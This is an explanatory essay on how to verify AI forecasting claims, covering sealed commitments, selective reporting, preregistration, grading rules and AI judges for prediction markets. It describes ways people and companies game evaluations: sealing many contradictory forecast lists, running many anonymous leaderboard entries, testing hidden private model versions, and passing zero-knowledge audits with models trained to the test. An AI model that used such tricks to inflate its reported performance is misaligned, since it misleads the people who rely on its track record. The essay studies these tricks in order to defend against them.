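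Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also publish a simulated leaderboard covering 50 rounds, on which Claude Opus 4.5 comes first with an edge of 0.005. The models named are real, but the results were generated from assumptions about how well such models forecast, to show how the scoring would work. The leaderboard is therefore not evidence that Claude can beat Polymarket. In the May 2026 revision, they left live results for a later version.

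### Opening before or after the outcome

In Foresight Arena, agents reveal their forecasts before the contract reads the outcomes. Before the event happens, an agent can't selectively withhold its failed forecasts, because the outcome is still unknown. It could do so if the event happens during the reveal period.

Opening the commitment after the outcome keeps the forecast private for longer but lets the forecaster withhold failures. Suppose a forecaster seals 100 forecasts of 80%, and 80 of the events happen. Each forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the Brier score across all 100 is 0.16. If the forecaster opens only the 80 forecasts whose events happened, the score improves to 0.04.

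The organisers could replace each unopened forecast with a neutral 50%, much as ForecastBench does when a model gives no answer to certain questions. That is reasonable when answers are due before anyone knows the outcome, but here it would still reward hiding failures, because a neutral forecast scores 0.25 and an opened forecast that failed scores 0.64. By leaving the 20 failures sealed, the forecaster would improve their score from 0.16 to 0.082. A safer rule gives every unopened forecast a score of 1, the worst possible, so that opening it can never make the result worse. This rule is harsh on honest forecasters who lose their salt, and the organisers can apply it only to seals they know about.

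In George's app, forecasters set a publication date when sealing a claim. The server decrypts its stored copy and publishes it on that date, so forecasters cannot later choose to keep the claim hidden. They also cannot delete claims, which stops them from sealing many similar ones and removing those that turn out wrong. However, the server sees each claim before encrypting it, and George admits to being able to decrypt any claim early. Cryptographers are working on encryption that nobody can open before a set time, but George considers it too immature to use.

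### Which model wrote the answer

A valid seal shows that someone had a certain text by a certain date, but it doesn't show whether the text came from the model named on it, another model or a person.

Foresight Arena's agents register in a public directory on the blockchain. QuickNode's *benchmark-opus-4.7* (2026) shows the entry for one agent, registered on April 28, 2026, and lists its model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The model name appears only in a description the registrant supplied, and independent validation is marked "Coming Soon". The page also gives the agent a reputation score of 91, none of which comes from its Brier score. About 41 points come from full marks for reliability and for showing no sign of fake accounts, and the other 50 come from a single client's rating.

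*ERC-8004*, the Ethereum standard behind the directory, lists stronger, optional checks. Other parties can re-run an agent's work, staking money that they can lose if they cheat. Special hardware can confirm which program the agent ran, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output.

Human help is harder to detect. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten problems from their own research for the First Proof challenge. They had sealed the ground truth by uploading encrypted solutions in advance, so no model could have learned the answers from the upload. The rules prohibited mathematical help from people. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI gave the model no proof strategies,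 but experts reviewed its output and asked it to expand some answers. The company first thought that six answers were probably right and later withdrew one.

By asking the model to expand an answer, an expert can signal that the argument is promising or has a gap, even if the request contains no mathematics. Sealing the submissions would not have shown how much this helped. To find out, an outsider would need the full record of what people typed, or would have to run the model without the company's staff.

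### Signed predictions and proofs about models

Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, proposed an early way to tie a prediction to a model. They were concerned with systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. A company accused of discrimination could secretly update its model and deny that the old one had ever made unfair decisions.

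In one scheme, a company hashes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It generates a pair of keys from this hash, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It then uses the secret key to sign each prediction together with its input. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, so the company cannot later deny having issued the prediction.

The company can still run a different model and sign its output with the old model's key. Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose that independent experts re-run the model under a confidentiality agreement. This works only if the experts can reproduce the original conditions. Many models use random numbers when they answer, so the company would have to save those too. An AI forecaster that searches the web is even harder to reproduce, because web pages change.

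A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can remove the need for a re-run. The company publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then supplies a proof with each answer that the committed model produced this output from this input. The weights stay secret. Balan and colleagues explain that this would also protect customers who pay for a powerful model from secretly being served a cheaper one. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and in 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no working system that covered everything from the training data to the final answer.

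Even a perfect proof of this kind has limits for forecasting. It treats the prompt as just part of the input, so readers need to see the prompt to know that no human expert wrote "the answer is about 83%" in it. The developer could also run the model fifty times with different random numbers and submit the answer it liked best, unless the rules fixed the random numbers in advance.

These tools can also fail when a company uses them to certify that its model is good. Typically, an auditor chooses test data, then the company commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it is, say, 99% accurate on that data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a company that sees the test data before committing can pass with a poor model by inventing training data designed around the test and then honestly training the model on it.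 One of their models scored over 99% on the test data but under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the manipulation.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, three of them because they appeared to rely on public test data. The cryptography worked as intended in all of these attacks. The company had committed to the model, and the model had passed. But the company could see the test data before it committed, so the remedy is to make it commit first.

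When a model forecasts future events, the commitment naturally comes before the outcome. A developer could commit to a model's weights in January, have the model forecast events in February and later prove that the January model made the forecasts.

### When a public post is enough

Most forecasts don't need a cryptographic seal, because a dated public post fixes an answer just as firmly if someone other than the author keeps a copy. PRML's developer set a public test for the project and said the work would be scaled back if the test wasn't met by December 1, 2026. The Manifund page now gives February 1, 2027 and a broader criterion. The developer added a note explaining the change, but without an archived copy, readers would have had to rely on the developer's honesty. Samaya's earnings forecasts didn't need cryptography either, because Fortune already had a copy.

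Sealing is useful when other people could benefit from copying the answer. A post from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, explains that when people vote openly on facts, everyone has a reason to wait and see what the others say, so the votes pile up at the last moment. In an open forecasting contest, a latecomer could average the earlier entries and do well without any research. A common deadline for sealed answers prevents this, as long as the entrants want to keep their answers private. If they want to collude, sealing helps them, because each can show the others an answer that they can check against the published hash.

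Secrecy also matters when publishing a prediction could change the outcome, or when a judgment is dangerous to reveal. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found many security flaws in software. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of them had not yet been fixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to the details and promised to release the details once patches were in place. Readers will then be able to confirm that the company knew of each flaw by the date of its commitment, but not how much of the work the model did alone.

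The main drawback of sealing is that nobody can criticise the prediction while there is still time to fix it. A reader of an open forecast might point out that the question is ambiguous, or that the event is almost certain and so predicting it shows no skill. With a sealed forecast, readers can't spot these problems until after the outcome, when the forecaster has a stake in how people read the wording. Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by sealing as little as possible. Foresight Arena publishes its questions and scoring rule and hides only the probabilities, so anyone can object to a badly worded question before the round closes.

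## Selective reporting and the need to count every prediction

Germany won the 2014 World Cup final 1–0 with a goal by Mario Götze in extra time. A Twitter account that claimed to expose corruption in FIFA, football's governing body, appeared to have predicted the score, the scorer and the timing before the match, and the dates on its posts were genuine. According to Maloy, in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*, a hoaxer can do this by posting every possible outcome from a locked account, deleting the wrong guesses after the match and then unlocking it. Someone took a screenshot of this account's wrong guesses before the owner deleted them.

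Lumley (2014), a statistician, pointed out in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* that Twitter can prove somebody made a prediction, but not that they didn't also make a different one. Lumley considered a dated prediction good evidence only if many people shared it before the event or the event was extremely improbable. Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the World Cup semi-final would have been improbable enough for a prediction of it to qualify, but a prediction that Götze would score did not.

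### 1,024 sealed lists

A cryptographic seal, like a dated tweet, doesn't show how many other predictions the forecaster made. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways. A forecaster who seals a separate list of predictions for each combination of outcomes is certain to have one list that is entirely correct. After the events, they can open that list, which has a valid seal, and not disclose the others.

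Readers don't know the denominator, the number of predictions the forecaster picked this one from. The 1,024 lists contain 10,240 answers, and half of them are wrong because half the lists say yes to each event and half say no. If the forecaster gave every answer with complete certainty, the opened list has a Brier score of 0, but the score over all the lists is 0.5, twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

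A forecaster who doesn't need a guaranteed perfect list can cheat with far fewer lists. With 128 well-chosen lists, the forecaster can guarantee that one gets at least nine of the ten events right. Real events also tend to have favourites. If the ten events are independent and each has a favourite with an 80% chance, the forecaster can seal one list with all the favourites, ten with a single upset and 45 with two upsets. There is a 68% chance that one of those 56 lists is perfect.

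A simple program could have written bare lists of yes and no answers in 2014. An AI system can also attach research and a plausible argument to each list, making the surviving one look like the work of a skilled analyst. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that running another version of an experiment on an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas researchers have to recruit and pay human subjects. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for a person's estimate to drift towards a number they have just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, depending on the model, the wording and other reasonable choices. A researcher could therefore have published almost any conclusion while describing the method truthfully.

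Fast computing also weakens Lumley's exception for improbable events. Twenty yes-or-no events have about a million possible combinations of results, and a laptop can hash a prediction for every combination in seconds and put all the hashes under one timestamp. Early publicity is better protection, because people would almost certainly notice a forecaster drawing attention to a thousand contradictory predictions.

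### Testing the remedies

An append-only registry accepts new entries but never deletes old ones. It would have exposed the World Cup account, because the account's wrong guesses would have stayed beside the right ones. But a registry contains only what people file there, and a forecaster can spread predictions over several registries, or over several names in the same one.

Cheating is harder for forecasters if somebody else sets the questions and every entrant must answer all of them. If an organiser publishes 200 questions and an entry has 140 answers, anyone can see that 60 are missing. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer every question for this reason. The rule fixes how many predictions count in each entry, but it doesn't limit how many complete entries one person can submit.

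If the organiser knew that all 1,024 lists came from the same forecaster, scoring every unopened answer as 1, the worst result, would remove the benefit of opening only the perfect list. Doing so would give the forecaster an average of 0.999, while opening every list would give them a better average of 0.5.

Timed encryption, once it is mature enough to use, would open every forecast on a set date without the forecaster's help. The organiser would still need to penalise entries that turn out to be gibberish. Even then, one person could submit the 1,024 lists under 1,024 names, and readers would see what looked like one brilliant forecaster among many poor ones.

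All of these remedies therefore depend on limiting each forecaster to one identity. An organiser can ask for a passport or a company registration, but a company can still enter through subsidiaries or employees. The organiser can also charge for each entry. At $50 an entry, 1,024 lists would cost $51,200, which would stop a hobbyist but might be a reasonable marketing expense for a company.

A named company dealing with a single journalist can't use this trick nearly as easily. When Samaya gave Fortune its earnings forecasts, it could not have included a second, contradictory list without Fortune noticing. There is no sign that Samaya offered the same test to other publications, but Fortune could not have ruled that out from the spreadsheet alone.

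### A thousand addresses on Foresight Arena

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that agents in Foresight Arena, their blockchain forecasting contest, build up a track record that "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". They describe a buyer who checks a seller's whole forecasting history without having to trust the organiser. This works for one address, because its owner can't delete a forecast after revealing it. But a seller may have a thousand addresses, so the history of one may not be the seller's whole record.

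Anyone with an Ethereum address can enter the contest, and creating an address is free. Each agent is limited to one commitment and one reveal per round, but an operator can run many agents. A relay service pays the transaction fees, so extra entries cost the operator almost nothing. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov leave a system of deposits to future work, and they describe no penalty for an agent that commits to forecasts and never reveals them.

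A round has about seven yes-or-no questions, so an operator with 128 addresses can cover every possible result. If the market prices are all near 50%, the address with every answer right will beat the market by 0.25. No operator could cover every result of 50 rounds, but one with many addresses can still benefit from luck. Suppose an operator has 1,000 addresses and each one moves every 50% price up or down by nine points at random. Over 350 questions, the average address will do worse than the market by 0.008, but the luckiest will beat it by about 0.007, which is more than the top agent's edge of 0.005 in the contest's simulated leaderboard.

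The blockchain has an advantage over private records because all 1,000 addresses remain public. Readers can count them without knowing who owns them, and ask how well the best of that many entrants would do by luck. This doesn't protect a buyer who looks only at the address the seller recommends.

### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers can report selectively within a single trial. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. A team that chooses the main outcome afterwards has many chances to find a favorable result. In 2000 the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which researchers name their main outcome in advance.

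Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered in advance.

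Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't prove registration caused the decline. Ordinary heart care was also improving around 2000, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute took a larger part in running its trials. A shift towards comparing drugs with effective rivals probably doesn't explain the decline, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

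Psychology has tried a stronger remedy, the registered report. Before anyone knows the results, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the paper, so failed predictions get published too. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of this difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

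*Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons that grouped registered reports with ordinary pre-registered studies, and both found smaller differences. In one, 64% of the pre-registered studies had positive results, compared with 79% of the studies that weren't pre-registered. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%. Ordinary pre-registration doesn't oblige a journal to publish a negative result, which may be why it appears to have less effect.

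An early trial of registered reports included papers that tested for extrasensory perception. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers from the trial, found that 28.4% of the statistical tests in the unregistered papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in the registered ones. If none of the effects were real, about 5% of tests would pass the usual threshold by chance, which is close to the rate in the registered papers.

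Registration achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked new trials in five leading medical journals and sent the journals letters on 58 trials that had misreported their outcomes. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across the project's 67 trials, researchers left out 354 outcomes they had promised to report and added 357 new ones without saying so. For main outcomes, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate of discrepancies between the plan and the published paper was 31%.

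The checkers caught these teams because the teams had left public evidence of the change. AI forecasting has an advantage because a program can score every forecast directly from the registry, without waiting for the forecaster to write a paper.

### Meta's 27 private models

AI companies have been able to report selectively on Chatbot Arena, one of the field's best-known leaderboards. Visitors to the site, now called Arena, put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased models there under code names and make only one public. They counted 27 private models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers worked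 at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the site.

The simulated benefit of private testing was large, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. The main text gives about 50 points for the best of 20 versions, while a summary box gives about 100 points for the best of ten. Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

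Arena replied that the simulation had assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new votes came in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's side, adds that a company that picks the best of several different versions may really have found a better model, and that helping companies do this is part of a leaderboard's purpose.

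The two sides disagree less about luck than they seem to. In Cohere's test, each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If a company tested 27 identical copies with that much uncertainty, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high. With more votes per copy, the error would shrink towards Arena's figure. A gain of 50 or 100 points would probably require versions that voters liked to different degrees, in which case part of the gain would be genuine.

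Fresh votes can correct the released model's score, but they provide no information about the other 26 attempts. The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena avoided this point in its response. A company that publishes one good model after 27 attempts may be worse at building models than one that succeeds on its second attempt, but the leaderboard shows them as equal.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every result permanently and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. For an unreleased model, Arena sends the result privately to the developer, which can test several versions and withdraw any of them. If the developer later releases a version, Arena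 marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Outsiders can't see how many versions of a model a company tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically convincing. The answer depends on how similar the versions are. Near-identical models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so trying more of them adds few chances of a lucky high score. In their examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed tests. One model in third place had a lead over the next that would not be convincing if its developer had tried three or more versions. But 391 of the 394 leads of one model over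 the next were too small to be convincing even if each developer had tried only one version. Luck can also inflate the top score when every entrant is public. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that ranking the public entrants overstates the leader's score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

### Pre-registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

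Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, for example to decide which of 10,000 reviews are hostile. A researcher who wants a particular answer can keep changing the instructions and settings until the labels support it. Ordinary pre-registration does little to prevent this, because the model is already available and the researcher can run every version before filing the plan.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to using a model that has not yet been released. The researcher develops the method on current models, then registers the exact instructions, settings and analysis, and a rule for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, because otherwise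 the researcher could reject a model that gave an unwelcome result and wait for the next one.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer was 0%. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Across the full dataset, the second day was lower half the time. They tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models from four companies. They called a "hack" successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

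On the review task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, and on the diary task, 32 of 44 failed. The team had registered its own plan on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

Many of the diary hacks were probably luck. A model whose true rate is 50% will score at least 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. In the published results, about a quarter of all runs on the diary task crossed the threshold, and 12 of the 44 hacks (27%) worked again on the next model. A combination that had just succeeded was therefore hardly more likely than any other to succeed on the next model. On the review task, about 12% of all runs crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacks worked again on the next model, so some of those combinations carried over. The protocol is useful in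 both cases, because a lucky result misleads readers as much as a deliberate manipulation does, but the experiment is weaker evidence about manipulations that work reliably.

During the study, a researcher starting on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model. The protocol seems to preserve real findings. When Thomas and colleagues adjusted the diary data to contain a real difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the original model did.

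Waiting for a newer model without committing to a method would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher free to try them all would find one that worked.

The many-predictions attack works here too. If each hack has an independent 27% chance of surviving, a researcher who privately registers ten plans has a 96% chance that at least one will survive. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes every plan public after a set period. A researcher could still divide the plans between services or among colleagues. Thomas and colleagues suggest a single public registry for all such analyses, which would make it easier to find the other nine plans.

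## Fixing the question and the grading rule

Even if a registry holds every prediction a company has made, people can still disagree about what the predictions meant. Suppose an entry filed in December 2026 reads, "Open AI models will catch up with closed ones next year." An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. At the end of 2027, one reader could point to an open model that matches the best closed one on a mathematics test, while another could reply that open models are still months behind at programming. The two readers would grade the same unaltered entry differently.

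### Rewriting a vague prediction

A version that people could grade would give the probability that an open model has the top score on Arena's overall text leaderboard at noon UTC on December 31, 2027. The forecaster would add a few rules:

- A model is open if any member of the public can download its weights at that moment, whatever the licence.
- A tie with the best closed model counts as yes.
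- Scores that Arena marks as preliminary don't count.
- The source is the leaderboard on Arena's own website, with its default settings.
- If the leaderboard is offline or no longer exists, the grader uses the latest copy that the Internet Archive saved in December 2027. If there is no such copy, the question is void.

The forecaster can test the wording by inventing awkward outcomes, such as a leaderboard that goes offline on December 30, and asking two strangers to grade them separately. If the strangers disagree, the forecaster still has time to fix the rules.

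A precise question can be narrower than what the forecaster meant to predict. Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, so an open model could rank first because people like its style, even if it is worse at difficult work. A forecaster who means something broader can file several questions that use different sources.

Betting markets show what happens when a question lacks a clear grading rule, because people with money at stake look for every ambiguity. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit before July 2025, which drew over $200 million in trading. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders disagreed about whether that was a suit, and the question was finally resolved as "no".

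a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, describes two other failures. After Venezuela's presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders disagreed about which source should decide. Another question asked when a US government shutdown would end, according to a government website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so people who had correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets. Two strangers would have graded that question alike, and both would have had to give the wrong date.

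*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents for this kind of rewriting. The agents drafted 14,073 rough questions from news articles and company forecasts, then searched the web and added exact criteria. Other agents rejected questions that were poor, ambiguous or hard to resolve, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. A human expert checked 100 of these and found three that nobody could grade because the data they relied on was unavailable. In one case, a government shutdown had stopped data collection.

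Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 96% of the questions are valid, and note that Metaculus voids about 8% of its own. The sample is too small to show that the agents do better than Metaculus, because the true share of void questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions rejected 8% as flawed and considered another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

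### Who grades, and which questions count

The grader should be someone who gains nothing from either answer. Polymarket settles many questions through UMA, a system in which anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. If a dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it. a16z crypto objects that large holders may vote on questions they have bet on.

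The rules for dropping questions have to be equally firm. The forecaster who sealed 100 forecasts of 80% would have a Brier score of 0.118 instead of 0.16 if the grader voided eight of the 20 failures as ambiguous. Dropping eight in 100 would not look suspicious, since Metaculus voids about that share of its questions. The grader should therefore decide which questions are void without seeing the forecasts.

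The grading rule also has to cover missing answers. If the organiser replaces them with 50%, forecasters never expect to gain by skipping a question, because a 50% forecast always scores 0.25 and they expect an honest forecast to score no worse. If the organiser uses the crowd's forecast instead, as ForecastBench does for some questions, a system that is worse than the crowd can improve its expected score by not answering.

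### Three metrics, three winners

The choice of metric can determine which forecaster ranks first. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a forecaster gave more than 50% to what happened. The log score is the average of −ln(p) over all questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. Suppose three people forecast ten events, all of which happen.

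| Forecaster | Forecasts | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% for all ten | 100% | 0.160 | 0.511 |
| Ben | 99% for nine, 0.1% for one | 90% | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| Carla | 70% for nine, 40% for one | 90% | 0.117 | 0.413 |

Ana wins on accuracy, Ben on the Brier score and Carla on the log score. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so Ana isn't penalized for staying close to 50%. Ben was almost certain that one event wouldn't happen, and it did. He still wins on the Brier score because its penalty for a single question can't exceed 1. The log score has no upper limit, and his penalty for that forecast is 6.9. If he had said 0%, it would have been infinite.

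The Brier and log scores are both proper, so either is a reasonable choice. The log score suits situations where a confident mistake would be disastrous. Accuracy is a poor main metric because someone who believes an event has a 60% chance scores just as well by saying 100%.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a reversal of this kind in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, where they compared ten methods for predicting how 18 Polymarket questions would settle. A neural network that read individual trades had the highest accuracy, but the latest market price had the best Brier and log scores. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

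Some tests also report calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the better-calibrated forecast is worse. If 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecast is badly calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won, not 10%, but it is more useful. It also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

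The Brier score favours skill on uncertain questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125. Someone who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10 and wins, because lower is better. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. A developer that reports all three still has to say beforehand which one decides the ranking, or it can headline whichever looks best.

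### How often the grade is wrong

Formal disputes are rare. Jia and colleagues counted 4,334 disputes among about 2.1 million proposed answers (0.2%) to Polymarket questions up to September 1, 2026. In October 2025, Wen and colleagues found that 558 of 140,582 questions had been disputed, and that traders had bet a total of $972 million on those 558. These figures don't give the error rate, because a losing trader can challenge a correct answer, and nobody may bother to challenge a wrong answer to an obscure question.

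Better wording may not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues showed four language models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked the models to identify that half. The best model was right 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports and confusing events, though the models may also have missed ambiguities that a trader would find.

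AI systems now grade some tests of AI forecasters, and these graders also make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for a system that resolved questions by searching the web. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro graded each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion if they disagreed. When checked against a human expert's grades on 100 questions, the system got two yes-or-no answers wrong and failed to void two questions. That suggests an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

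The AI graders had particular trouble with obscure events that might not have happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini graders got it wrong because they found no news of such additions and took that as proof there were none.

Gemini 3 Pro also had the best Brier score in this test, 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. A model that grades its own forecasts may make the same mistake about the evidence when it forecasts and when it grades, and so mark a wrong forecast as correct. About two in 100 yes-or-no grades were wrong, so this probably doesn't explain the whole lead, but using a grader from another developer would have removed the doubt.

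Using several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three small or older models the same evidence on 1,189 Kalshi questions. Combining their votes produced 83.4% accuracy, one percentage point above the best single model. When DeepSeek V3 was wrong, Llama 3.3 was also wrong 77% of the time. Having the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because they often abandoned a right answer after reading a confident argument for the wrong one.

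However, on the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. This supports one of the designs in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), in which AI grades the clear cases and people grade the rest. The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking only the 131 questions on which the Gemini graders disagreed would take about 28 hours, compared with about 325 hours for all 1,499. People would still need to check a random sample of the unanimous grades, because the models can all be wrong together.

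### Why wrong grades reward hedging

If graders make mistakes, a forecaster can improve their expected score by reporting less confidence than they have. Suppose an event has probability q, and the grader records the wrong outcome a fraction e of the time, at random. The probability that the record says yes is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + 2e(0.5 − q).

The score depends on the recorded outcome, so a proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability that the grader will record a yes, rather than q, the probability that the true answer is yes. If 5% of grades are wrong, the best report is a tenth of the way from q towards 50%, so a forecaster who believes 99% should report 94%.

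Doing this gains little under the Brier score, because reporting the honest 99% worsens the expected score by only about 0.002. Under the log score, it worsens the expected score by about 0.057, because the log score heavily penalizes a very confident forecast that is graded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues calculate the benefit of a cruder strategy, capping extreme forecasts. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and 5% of grades are wrong, a forecaster gets the best log score by never going below 9% or above 91%. Capping improves the score, but readers can no longer tell a near-certain event from a merely likely one.

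Organisers should choose which questions to re-check at random or by a rule that ignores the forecasts. Re-checking only the confident forecasts that seem to have failed would correct errors that hurt forecasters but leave those that helped them.

### Naming an AI judge in advance

In the a16z crypto article, Hall proposes that whoever creates a betting market should name the AI model that will settle it, including the exact version, and publish its prompt before trading opens. Committing both to a blockchain would stop anyone from changing them later. Traders could also see which sources the model would read, and avoid the market if they didn't like the arrangement. The publisher has a financial interest in the subject through its investment in Kalshi, which it mentions in *What happens when markets become computers?*

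The proposal would stop anyone from choosing a sympathetic judge after the event, and the judge would have no bet of its own. Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for them if they are predictable. That is less satisfactory for a track record, because if everyone knows that a certain model reads "suit" narrowly, a good score may show skill at predicting the model rather than the event.

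Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a losing trader could run it again and get the opposite result. Wen and colleagues ran each model in their experiment three times on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of them, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%. The market's creator could specify an odd number of runs and take the majority answer. The creator should also name a backup model in case the first one's developer withdraws it before the question resolves.

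### Tampering with the source

Even when the judge is fixed in advance, the source it relies on can be false. In November 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and the market relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market and some stood to make up to 33,000%. Shortly before the market was settled, the map changed to show Russian control of a key intersection. The market paid out, and by the next morning the change had disappeared.

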